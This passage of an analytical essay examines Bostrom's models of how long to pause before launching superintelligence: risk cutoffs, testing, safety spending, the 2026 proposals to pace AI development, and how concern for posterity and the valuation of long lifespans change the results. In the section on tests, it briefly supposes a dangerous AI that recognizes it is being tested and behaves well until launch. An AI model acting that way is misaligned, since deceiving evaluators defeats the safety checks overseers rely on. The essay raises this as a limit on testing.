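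The best pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. If medicine cut that rate to 0.07% per year before the launch, the best pause at a 50% AI risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. If the world became more dangerous and the death rate doubled, the best pause at a 20% AI risk would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments need trials and time to spread, while nearly superhuman AI could soon help people make weapons.

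### Letting tests decide

In another version of the model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom assumes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have lowered its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk at the time of a test has a 30% chance of failing it.

The seven risks average 50% at the start, and the average falls to 40% by the first test. The estimate then drops to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. The best plan is therefore to launch sooner after passes and keep working after failures, rather than to set a launch date in advance. With the system available now and 5% progress in the five-year stage, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's true initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

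Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait, and it can lower or raise the risk at launch. In that scenario, it raises the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the five-year stage is 10% instead, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off, because they spend less time waiting to launch systems that were already fairly safe.

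The benefit is modest, at most 3.6% of expected utility across the eight scenarios, partly because the tests are weak. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Real tests could be more informative and help researchers find what to fix. They could also be worse, because the model assumes that dangerous systems fail more often, but a system that recognized a test and behaved well until its launch would pass. As Bostrom stresses, tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

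### Paying for safety while waiting

The waiting models take the speed of safety research as given, while the spending models of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley leave out the launch date. Combining the two kinds of model shows that people who hope for much longer lives should want to spend more on safety than people who don't.

At a 3% discount rate, the average person has 18.2 discounted years left without superintelligence and 32.6 after a successful launch. If the 18.2 years are worth $10 million, each discounted year is worth about $550,000. Cutting launch risk by one percentage point saves 1% of 32.6 years, or about $179,000 per person. For someone who expects no extra life from AI, the same cut is worth $100,000.

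| Years left after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching | Value of removing one point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | $100,000 |
| 80 | 23% | $129,000 |
| 200 | 36% | $157,000 |
| 1,400 | 44% | $179,000 |

Both columns rise together because a better future justifies a larger gamble and also means losing more if the gamble fails. Someone who is optimistic about longevity but opposes safety spending is making a mistake by their own values, unless they think the money would achieve nothing.

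The size of the increase depends on the assumptions. Using the US health department's 23.1 discounted years instead of 18.2 lowers the $179,000 figure to $141,000 and the 44% cutoff to 29%. Without discounting, removing one point would be worth $3.5 million, which is too large a sum for the value of a statistical life to be a guide.

The higher value makes a given safety budget easier to justify. At $179,000 per point, spending $100 billion a year for ten years would be worthwhile if it removed just 1.6% of a 1% risk. The lower value would require about 3%.

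Spending on safety can also make the wait more productive. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, with a 3% discount rate. If extra spending raised the rate of safety progress to 11%, each person would gain about 0.13 discounted years, worth roughly $70,000. The best wait would lengthen from 2.6 years to 3.0, and the risk at launch would fall from 15.1% to 14.2%. Spending and waiting support each other, because a year's delay is worth more when researchers get more done in it. The cost of raising the rate that much is unknown, a gap that also weakens Jones's spending estimates.

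### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In 2026 people inside the AI industry began asking for something like these pauses. In June the AI company Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modeled on nuclear arms control, according to Scientific American. Anthropic said the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

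In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He knows that slower progress could delay cures. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline includes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He also rejects comparing AI to a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because developers' choices change the odds. This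 is a good objection to treating a 97% or 44% cutoff as advice, but the waiting rule already accounts for it.

Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. This delay is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk.

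About 21 million people would die during a 126-day delay. At a 20% risk and without discounting, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by only about 0.7 percentage points at the death rate Bostrom assumes, or 0.2 points at the actual death rate. In his multi-stage model, the first 3.6 months of safety work with the finished system lower a 20% risk by six points. Even if safety progress is a tenth that fast, the delay is worthwhile at the actual death rate.

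The proposals also resemble his advice in that the wait comes late, when researchers have the real model to study. But he recommends one pause before a general launch, while Amodei's wait would apply to each new model and would begin before the company used that model to work on the next one. A fixed number of days also doesn't depend on what the tests find. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, mentions waiting until a model meets some condition instead, but prefers a minimum number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The developer would file a fingerprint of the model with an auditor and could then use the model only for safety testing until the time was up.

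### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some apply much more to a long ban than to a wait of two or three months.

A pause could push AI development underground, to less cooperative countries or, if the law exempts national security, into the military. Under an international agreement, some countries might cheat and others might accuse them of it. This is a serious problem even for a short wait, because a four-month delay could eliminate a leading developer's whole advantage. Amodei proposes keeping export controls on China while seeking a safety agreement with it. That could preserve a lead long enough to leave time for caution, though the controls may also make an agreement harder to reach.

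Another danger is that unused progress builds up during a pause. If hardware and algorithms keep improving, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, and society would have had less time to adapt to weaker systems. The waiting period in annawang restricts the use of a new model inside the company but lets training continue, because blocking training would create this buildup. This slows AI less than blocking training would.

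A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Each time the launch date arrived, people might postpone it again. For someone who counts on AI to extend their life, an endless series of short delays is as bad as a ban. A fixed end date would make endless delay less likely, as would competition among companies. The danger is greatest under a strictly enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere. Such a ban might also require oppressive enforcement.

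The public may also ignore later warnings if a pause comes too early or a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen. Badly written rules could add paperwork without improving safety. These risks are reasons to tie a pause to particular capabilities and to tests that could change the decision, and to write the rules before a crisis. Bostrom concedes that even a failed campaign for a pause could have benefits, such as more money for safety research.

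His list shows that the time gained in a real pause may be worth less than the same time in a model. A year that would remove two percentage points of risk under ideal conditions might remove only one if some of the work moved to careless developers. At a 20% risk, removing one point would still justify the year at the actual death rate, but not at the death rate Bostrom uses. The list gives no probabilities, however, so it can't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

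Another problem for the 2026 proposals is distrust of the people making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is the worst option but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's plans met a chilly reception outside his company. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

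Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve the next ones, and has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. This is the kind of pause Bostrom finds most attractive, in which a leading developer gives up part of its lead without a new law or enforcement agency. It is also a small pause, since a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days in the model that Gould and Bostock used.

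## The objection that living people want more than their own survival

Bostrom's models measure every gain and loss by the length and quality of living people's own lives. But living people also care about things beyond their own lives. Parents want their grandchildren to have good lives, and many people want humanity and its languages, music and science to continue after they die. A policy meant to serve people alive today has to count these wishes, even if it gives future generations no weight for their own sake.

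Counting only living people's preferences is therefore different from counting only what happens to those people. Suppose a pollutant made everyone on Earth permanently infertile but did no other harm. Humanity would die out within about a century. Everyone alive would live as long as before, so a calculation of expected life-years would show almost no loss. But judged by living people's preferences, the loss would be enormous, because billions of them want children, grandchildren or simply a human future.

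Future generations then count only as much as living people want them to, so the policy can't require the extreme sacrifices that Shulman and Thornley fear from a longtermist government. How much the objection matters depends on how strongly people care about future generations, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### The debate over Bostrom's paper

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raised this objection in a 2026 comment on the forum version of Bostrom's paper. He argued that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand, and that counting quality-adjusted life years captures none of this. He added that in the surgery analogy, the patient's own preferences play no role and a utilitarian planner decides when to operate.

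Bostrom replies that the calculation doesn't settle who should decide, but this doesn't answer Kulveit's complaint about what the calculation leaves out. A patient might refuse an operation that would add twenty years to her life if it would also leave her infertile, so a doctor who told her only about the twenty years would be advising her badly.

Bostrom agreed that people have the preferences Kulveit listed. He said that love for one's children is a reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but love for one's parents is a reason to hurry, because a ten-year-old has time to wait for safer AI and an eighty-year-old doesn't. In Haggstrom's summary of the argument, affection is mostly mutual, so its effects mostly cancel out.

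This reply works fairly well for people who are already alive, but not for people who don't exist yet. A woman's wish for great-grandchildren isn't offset by their wish for her to get AI sooner, because they don't exist to have one. Shulman and Thornley argue similarly that if analysts count what I would pay for a benefit to you, they should also count my concern about what that benefit costs you, and that among living people the two cancel out. Concern for future generations doesn't cancel out, because they won't pay for anything we do now to keep humanity going.

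Bostrom said the wish that the world not end belonged in an analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he left for future work. He is entitled to postpone it, but this wish is the preference most likely to change his results. His subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", doesn't make the omission clear. One critic objected that existing people care about humanity's future, so considerations for them ought to include that concern.

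Bostrom also suggested that AI could make the world easier to understand, through better explanations and perhaps enhanced minds, and noted that most people already don't understand how most technology works. But many people may dislike a world transformed by superintelligence, however well it is explained to them. If their dislike made each year of life half as good as a year now, Bostrom's risk cutoff would fall only from 97% to 94%, assuming 1,400 years to gain and no discounting. With a 3% discount rate, it would fall from 44% to zero, because 32.6 discounted years at half value are worth less than the 18.2 discounted years that people already have.

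#### Whether people and governments act as if posterity matters

Another commenter argued that policymakers are far from indifferent to extinction. Governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. The commenter said nearly any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. The commenter also said that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality.

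The point about earlier generations holds even if a launch had little chance of extending their lives. If a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 more years, and otherwise leaves them with their usual 40, their life expectancy after such a launch is 53.6 years. By Bostrom's arithmetic, they should accept a 25% risk of extinction to get it. Few of us would want our great-grandparents to have taken that gamble, and probably few of them would have wanted to.

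Bostrom replied that governments care little about people who might live thousands of years from now, or even about foreigners alive today. They spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and by running up debts they may leave future generations worse off on balance. In his view, "benefit current citizens" describes their behavior less badly than "benefit all possible people equally". That is probably true, but the critic hadn't claimed that governments treat everyone equally. Someone can care much less about future people than about living ones and still think it would be terrible if no future people existed.

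A defender of Bostrom's approach asked how anyone could test the claim that people care strongly about humanity's long-term future. Birth rates are falling worldwide, people save too little even for their own old age, and they keep choosing cheap fossil fuels over protecting the climate. The defender accepted that most people care somewhat about posterity, but argued that this concern would change how much AI risk is tolerable only if it outweighed their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease and keeping their parents alive.

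Birth rates are weak evidence of whether people want humanity to continue. They show how many children people want to raise themselves, given the expense and effort. One more baby makes no noticeable difference to whether humanity survives, so wanting humanity to continue gives people little reason to have one. Climate policy is also hard to interpret. Each country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes its own, which discourages spending even where people care about future generations, and many of those who benefit from climate policy are already alive. Plans to contain nuclear waste for centuries are better evidence of concern for posterity, though they require a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a chance at a much longer life.

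Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but not their preferences, so the analysis leaves out Haggstrom's own concern for future generations. He anticipates the reply that people are confused and really want something closer to what Bostrom measures. He calls this reply paternalistic, and says he can't support paternalism that offers people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He guesses that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk they would take to live to 1,000, but he cites no survey.

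Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic: advancing the bold claim that humanity should hurry, then retreating when challenged to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular ethical view. Kulveit had warned that others would use the paper this way, and Bostrom conceded this was plausible. He defended the paper as ordinary philosophical practice, since his earlier papers had worked out what follows from caring about all possible future people, which is even further from how governments decide. The defense is reasonable, but it leaves open how the results would change if the analysis included what living people want for future generations.

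### A 10% chance of extinction and the death of 10% of people

Jones acknowledges that many people think a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of a random 10%, although his model treats the two as equal. These people are probably thinking about what would disappear along with humanity, since people who cared only about their own lives and about avoiding bereavement might prefer the gamble with extinction. If 10% of people die at random, someone with twenty close friends and relatives has an 88% chance of losing at least one of them. Under the gamble, that person has a 90% chance of losing nobody, and otherwise doesn't survive to mourn.

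In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), having children partly protects people who care about their descendants against their own mortality, because the children can outlive them. It gives no protection against extinction, which kills the children too. The risk of extinction therefore makes people discount the future more heavily, while in many models the ordinary risk of death does not.

The paper also finds that concern for posterity is a weaker reason for caution about AI for people who see greater danger to humanity from other sources. Someone who thinks that war and disease give humanity an unavoidable 1% chance of extinction every year expects it to last about another century. That person has less to lose from an AI catastrophe than someone who expects humanity to last ten thousand years.

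### What surveys show

The best-known evidence comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. People who choose the latter find extinction "uniquely bad", since they think losing the last 20% is worse than losing the first 80%.

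Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 1,251 people in the British sample to one of five versions of the question. They repeated the study with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share of people with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
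| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people given the plain question seem to have thought mainly about the victims. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose when the victims were zebras, and when the cause was infertility and nobody died. In the American sample, though, the increase for infertility was too small to rule out chance. The share rose further when the question mentioned the future. In a separate sample of 71 people whose top cause was reducing existential risk, 86% of those with the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad even without a prompt.

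Those who doubt that people care about posterity cite the 23% who found extinction uniquely bad without prompting, while others cite the 77% who did with prompting. The unprompted answers may reflect what people care about in ordinary life, or they may show only that people hadn't thought about the future. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which supports the second explanation. But the prompts also hinted at an answer, since people who are told that humanity will have a future "better than today in every conceivable way" can't easily say that losing it hardly matters.

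The question is also a demanding test of concern for humanity's continuation. If every death is equally bad, the first difference contains four times as many deaths as the second. The second can be greater only if the end of humanity is at least as bad, in itself, as the deaths of another 60% of the people alive, or nearly five billion. Someone who thought it as bad as four billion deaths would still choose the first. The 23% who chose the second therefore care a great deal about humanity's continuation, while the other 77% may care a lot or not at all.

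*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed online samples in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. Between 66% and 70% of participants said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next century, compared with 78% in an earlier American sample surveyed by Schubert and colleagues. Between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Americans' strongest reasons for calling it bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of the people dying. These reasons support Kulveit's claim that people object to more than their own deaths.

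The median American in a sample of 185 wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction. The median guess at current spending was 2%, vastly more than the world spends on AI safety. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how much to spend, but they suggest that people want the world to spend much more than they think it does.

People were less enthusiastic when they had to choose between goals. In the same sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when Coleman and colleagues asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Participants also said how likely extinction this century would have to be before it deserved top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, far above their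 estimates of the actual likelihood, 5% and 15%.

Further explanation didn't change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered their median threshold for making extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they didn't rank extinction higher relative to other issues. A 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't raise its priority either.

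These results count against both the idea that most people would give up almost anything for humanity's survival and a model in which they place no value on posterity. But none of the questions measured how much personal risk or sacrifice people would accept for a given cut in extinction risk, and setting a risk cutoff requires that number.

### What people would pay for humanity's future

Cost-benefit analysis can include these wishes through altruistic willingness to pay, the amount living people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, including concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when others violate their moral commitments, and that the amount they would pay to prevent a violation measures their loss.

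American agencies have already given weight to what people want for others. The Justice Department once justified rules on access to buildings partly by noting that people who don't use wheelchairs might pay a few pennies each to help those who do. It also estimated what the public would pay to prevent rape, and used the figure to support a prison regulation. A federal appeals court rejected a measure of environmental damage because it ignored the value people place on wilderness they never expect to visit. Wanting humanity to exist in the year 2300 is a similar preference, since nobody who holds it expects to be alive then.

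Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it. They think this would be enough to build extensive refuges for survivors of a catastrophe. The sum is nearly as much as the main philanthropic funders expect to give for AI safety in 2026. The $5 is an illustration and doesn't come from a survey. Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists will persuade people to pay more, and point to environmentalism, which grew from a fringe movement into a major cause in about sixty years.

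People who care about posterity can give to charity, but many people will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too. A tax can guarantee that others contribute, which a donation can't.

The same concern can raise the budget for AI safety. Jones adds future generations to his spending model, counting as many future people as there are people alive now. He values each of their lives at twice an average American's remaining life, since a newborn has about twice as many years left as a 40-year-old. He describes this as tripling the value at stake. The change raises his recommended budget from 15.8% of GDP a year to 29.5%. Across his random simulations, the average budget rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of simulations in which the best budget is zero falls from 33% to 15%.

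Those percentages are too high for the same reason Jones's other estimates are. With the cost corrected, tripling the value at stake raises the best baseline budget from zero to about 3% of GDP a year. On those assumptions, concern for posterity determines whether a country should spend anything to reduce a 1% risk.

Jones calls this amount of altruism modest, but it adds $20 million to the $10 million value of a life, so removing one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth an extra $200,000 to each person. Someone who pays $5 a year for ten years could care more or less than that, depending on how much the payment lowers the risk. If the $50 lowered it by a hundredth of a percentage point, the payment would imply that humanity's continuation was worth $500,000 to that person. If it lowered the risk by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, the implied value would be $50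 million. A survey that asks how much people would pay therefore has to specify the reduction in risk.

### How far concern for posterity lowers the risk cutoff

Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence now and never launching it can include this concern. Let L₀ be the years a person has left without superintelligence, and L₁ the years they would have after a successful launch. Let F be the value they place on humanity's continuation, measured in years of their own life. If humanity would survive without superintelligence, then launching at a risk x is better when (1 − x) × (L₁ + F) is greater than L₀ + F. The cutoff is therefore:

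cutoff = (L₁ − L₀) / (L₁ + F)

The table applies this to three versions of the gamble. In the first two, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The third uses Jones's assumption that AI halves mortality, with a 1% discount rate, and ignores any gain in consumption.

| Value of humanity's continuation, compared with one's own remaining life | 1,400 years, no discounting | 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | Mortality halved, 1% discount rate |
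|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 44% | 25% |
| 0.6 times as much | 96% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 times | 92% | 21% | 10% |
| 10 times | 76% | 7% | 3% |
| 100 times | 25% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The second row corresponds to the lowest value at which someone would call extinction uniquely bad in the survey by Schubert and colleagues. It assumes that people weigh their own life against posterity the same way they weighed everyone's lives in the survey. This is a large assumption, because people often judge an outcome terrible without being willing to give up much to prevent it. The third row corresponds to Jones's modest altruism.

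Modest concern for posterity barely lowers the 97% cutoff. For someone who values 1,400 years of life at 35 times the 40 they now expect, even two more lifetimes' worth of concern is small in comparison. Their cutoff would fall to 10% only if humanity's continuation mattered to them about 300 times as much as the rest of their own life. The objection is stronger for people who discount later years or expect a smaller gain in lifespan, because the same modest concern more than halves their cutoff.

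People may also want posterity to live well, and successful AI might help. If it doubled the value of humanity's future, the 21% cutoff in the table would rise to 48%, slightly above the cutoff for someone who cared nothing about posterity. Jones gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who adds up everyone's years of life would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction, however far ahead the planner looked. A grandmother who only wants there to be people in 500 years has no such reason to accept the risk, since there would be people then without AI.

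Even someone who wants posterity to have the benefits of AI can usually get them by waiting. A delay of a few years means death for some people now alive but takes almost nothing from a future that might last for thousands of years. Concern for posterity therefore also changes how long people should be willing to wait. If ρ is the discount rate and r the rate of safety progress, the waiting rule becomes:

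launch once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r × (1 + F/L₁))

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, with a 3% discount rate. People who care only about their own lives should launch after 2.6 years, when the risk reaches 15.1%. If they value humanity's continuation at twice their own remaining life, they should wait about 8 years, until the risk is 8.7%. If they value it at ten times as much, they should wait about 17 years, until the risk is 3.2%. Other dangers to humanity would shorten these waits slightly. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from another cause, which successful AI would remove, would reduce the 8-year and 17-year waits to about 7.5 and 15 years.

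## How much people value centuries of extra life

Bostrom gets his 97% cutoff by counting a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. But many people care less about a year the further off it is, and many would rather keep the decades they expect than gamble them for centuries. Either preference lowers the cutoff, but how far depends on the strength of the preference, which nobody has measured for lives this long.

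### The cutoff under more ordinary preferences

Bostrom's fuller models add pure time preference (ρ), the quality of life before and after superintelligence (q₀ and q₁), and curvature over lifespan (γ). With the mortality hazards m₀ and m₁ as before, launching now is better than never launching if the risk of extinction is below this cutoff:

cutoff = 1 − (A / B)^(1 − γ), where A = q₀ / (m₀ + ρ) and B = q₁ / (m₁ + ρ)

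At a 3% discount rate, with life no better than now, people can expect 18.2 quality-weighted years without superintelligence and 32.6 after a successful launch. The first number divided by the second is 0.558, so the cutoff without curvature is 44%. Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical curvature. Raising 0.558 to the power of 0.74 (1 − 0.26) gives 0.65, which lowers the cutoff to 35%. If life after the launch is twice as good as now, the 32.6 years count double, and the cutoff rises to 72% without curvature and 61% with it.

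The same formula gives these cutoffs for the other discount rates he uses:

| Discount rate | Life as good as now | With curvature of 0.26 | Life twice as good | Twice as good, with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% | 72% | 61% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% | 66% | 55% |

Discounting lowers the cutoff much more than curvature does. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as this year. Someone with that rate should accept a larger risk for 40 years of life twice as good as today's (a cutoff of 50%) than for 1,400 years of life no better than today's (44%).

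The case for accepting large risks therefore depends heavily on AI making life better, at least for people who discount at 3% or more. Making life twice as good is a lot to expect, since on the figures used earlier, infinite wealth and perfect health together would make it only about 1.4 times as good. At that level, the cutoff is 60% without curvature and 49% with it.

A 3% rate may also be too high. US regulators originally based their 3% rate on the return on government bonds, which doesn't measure how much people care about their own later years. As pure time preference, 3% means a 30-year-old gives a year of life at 80 less than a quarter of the weight of a year now, even if she is certain to be alive and healthy then. At 1%, the cutoff without curvature is 69%.

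### Where the curvature estimate comes from

Bostrom takes his curvature from health economics, where researchers have studied whether the tenth year of survival is worth as much to a patient as the first. They often describe the value of a life as its length raised to some power. A power of 1 means every year counts equally. Bostrom puts the usual estimates of the power between 0.65 and 0.85, which correspond to curvatures of 0.35 and 0.15, and uses 0.74 as his middle value. He cites Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), who fitted such curves to people's valuations of time in different states of health, and a Spanish study that tested which curve best predicts people's choices.

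In the Spanish study, *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues asked 977 adults to imagine ten years in various states of poor health followed by death. For each state that was better than death, people said how many years in full health would be just as good. Suppose someone answers seven. If every year counts equally, the state is 70% as good as full health. But if later years count less, the three years given up at the end of the decade are worth less than the earlier ones, so the state must be more than 70% as good as full health.

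The researchers then asked another 300 people to choose between sequences of good and bad health, and checked how well each curve, based on the first group's answers, predicted these choices. Counting every year equally gave predictions close enough to pass a statistical test for only 7 of 41 health states, compared with 32 for a power of 0.65. The published version, *Towards a better QALY model* (2006), reports the same power.

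If the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.65, the tenth year is worth about 30% as much as the first. This power corresponds to a curvature of 0.35, the top of Bostrom's range. At a 3% discount rate, it lowers the cutoff from 35% to 32%.

Craig, Rand and colleagues found a much stronger curve in *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*. They asked 5,367 people to choose repeatedly between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without them, and estimated a power of 0.415, which implies a curvature of 0.585 and a cutoff of 21%. But the estimate depended on the units used, ranging from 0.403 when lifespans were given in days to 0.654 when they were given in years. Years are the natural unit for a decision about superintelligence, and the figure for years nearly matches the Spanish one. Still, preferences that change this much with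 the wording are not a very firm basis for a decision that risks everyone's life.

These studies also don't separate curvature from impatience. People may value the tenth year less than the first because they have already had nine, or because it is ten years away. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues say that their curve reflects both effects and that separating them is difficult. The 35% cutoff includes both the curve and a 3% discount rate, so it probably counts some of people's impatience twice. Without the separate discount rate, the cutoff is 93% with Bostrom's curvature, 90% with the Spanish estimate and 77% with the strongest estimate from Craig and colleagues.

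The Spanish questions also involved no risk, since respondents compared one certain future with another. The researchers say the resulting curve can't be read as risk aversion under standard theory. Someone might value every year equally and still dislike gambling with all of them at once.

### From decades to centuries

None of this evidence covers a period close to 1,400 years. The Spanish respondents imagined ten years, and the sequences in the second survey differed only in their first year. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues call for tests of longer durations and suggest that several biases in such answers may cancel out over longer periods. Applying their curve to superintelligence means assuming that the curve keeps its shape over a period 140 times as long.

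A power curve makes every doubling of life worth the same proportional gain, whether from five years to ten or from 700 to 1,400. This implies that people in health surveys would give up the same fraction of their remaining life to escape an illness, however long they have left. *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) describes the evidence for this prediction as mixed even at ordinary lengths of life.

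Bostrom introduces curvature with a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining life and tails kills you immediately. He thinks few people would accept, and that some would refuse even if heads also brought $10,000 or another year of life. Such a refusal shows that a person values the extra years less than the years they already expect to live, but not how much less. With a curvature of 0.26 and no discounting, a person would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of death to double their remaining life. Many people who refuse the coin flip would surely refuse the 40% gamble too.

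A more useful question is how large a chance of dying tonight you would accept to have 80 more healthy years instead of 40. The table shows what each answer implies for 1,400 years, without discounting, under two curves that are the same for the first doubling.

| Highest risk accepted to double 40 years | Curvature | Cutoff for 1,400 years, power curve | Cutoff for 1,400 years, exponential curve |
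|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 40% | 0.26 | 93% | 67% |
| 25% | 0.585 | 77% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 42% | 11% |

Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes about five doublings. On the power curve, a person who would accept a 10% risk for the first doubling would accept another 10% for each of the rest, for a combined risk of 42%.

On the exponential curve, each extra year counts a fixed percentage less than the one before. Suppose someone with 40 years left would accept at most a 10% risk of death to get 40 more. They value the second 40 years at one-ninth of the first 40, the next 40 at one-ninth of that, and so on, so all the centuries after the first 40 years add only about an eighth to the value of their life. The most risk they would accept for those centuries is 11%, and it would hardly rise if AI let people live forever.

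The Spanish data favor the power curve, since the exponential one passed the test for only 10 health states. But the respondents were weighing months and years of illness, so we can't tell from their answers whether a fourth century of health is worth nearly as much as a third. Bostrom also tries an exponential curve and gets broadly similar launch dates. But he matches it to the power curve at about 65 discounted years, so we learn little from that check about 1,400 undiscounted years. He acknowledges that the exponential curve can imply much more caution when discount rates are low and life after AI is much better.

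#### Why a curvature of 1 rules out any risk

The cutoff falls to zero as curvature approaches 1. Even without discounting, it is 30% at a curvature of 0.9. At 1 or above, a person should refuse any risk, no matter how many extra years of life they could gain.

This happens because the formula counts immediate death as zero remaining years, and these curves give zero years a value of minus infinity. A person with such preferences wouldn't cross a road to collect a fortune. People do cross roads, so either their curvature is below 1 or immediate death isn't infinitely bad for them. The estimates from health surveys are all well below 1, and the tolerance for risk in Bostrom's models depends on that.

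The result changes if people value their whole lives instead of only the years ahead, because someone who dies at 33 has still had 33 years. Suppose a 33-year-old would live to 73 without the gamble, or to 1,433 if AI goes well. With a curvature of 1 over the whole lifespan, the cutoff is 79% instead of zero, and with a curvature of 2 it is 44%. So even strong curvature needn't rule out the gamble, although the health studies' estimates don't carry over to this version because they measured curvature over remaining years.

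### Why wage studies can't fill the gap

The value of a statistical life (VSL) can't show which of the curves above is right, even though it mostly reflects workers' actual choices. A worker who takes a risk for extra pay reveals only how much the rest of an ordinary life is worth to him in money, not how that value divides among the years or what he would give for more of them.

Comparing workers of different ages might help in principle. With a curvature of 0.26 and no discounting, someone with 20 years left should value the rest of their life about 60% as much as someone with 40 years left. But income, health and family responsibilities also change with age, and no group of workers has more than about 60 or 70 years left.

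Wage data do little to constrain the value of very long lives. From the same value of a statistical life, the US health department derives values of $346,000 for each undiscounted year and $611,000 for each year discounted at 3%. A 1,400-year life is worth $484 million using the first value and about $20 million using the second. This 24-fold gap is entirely due to the discount rate.

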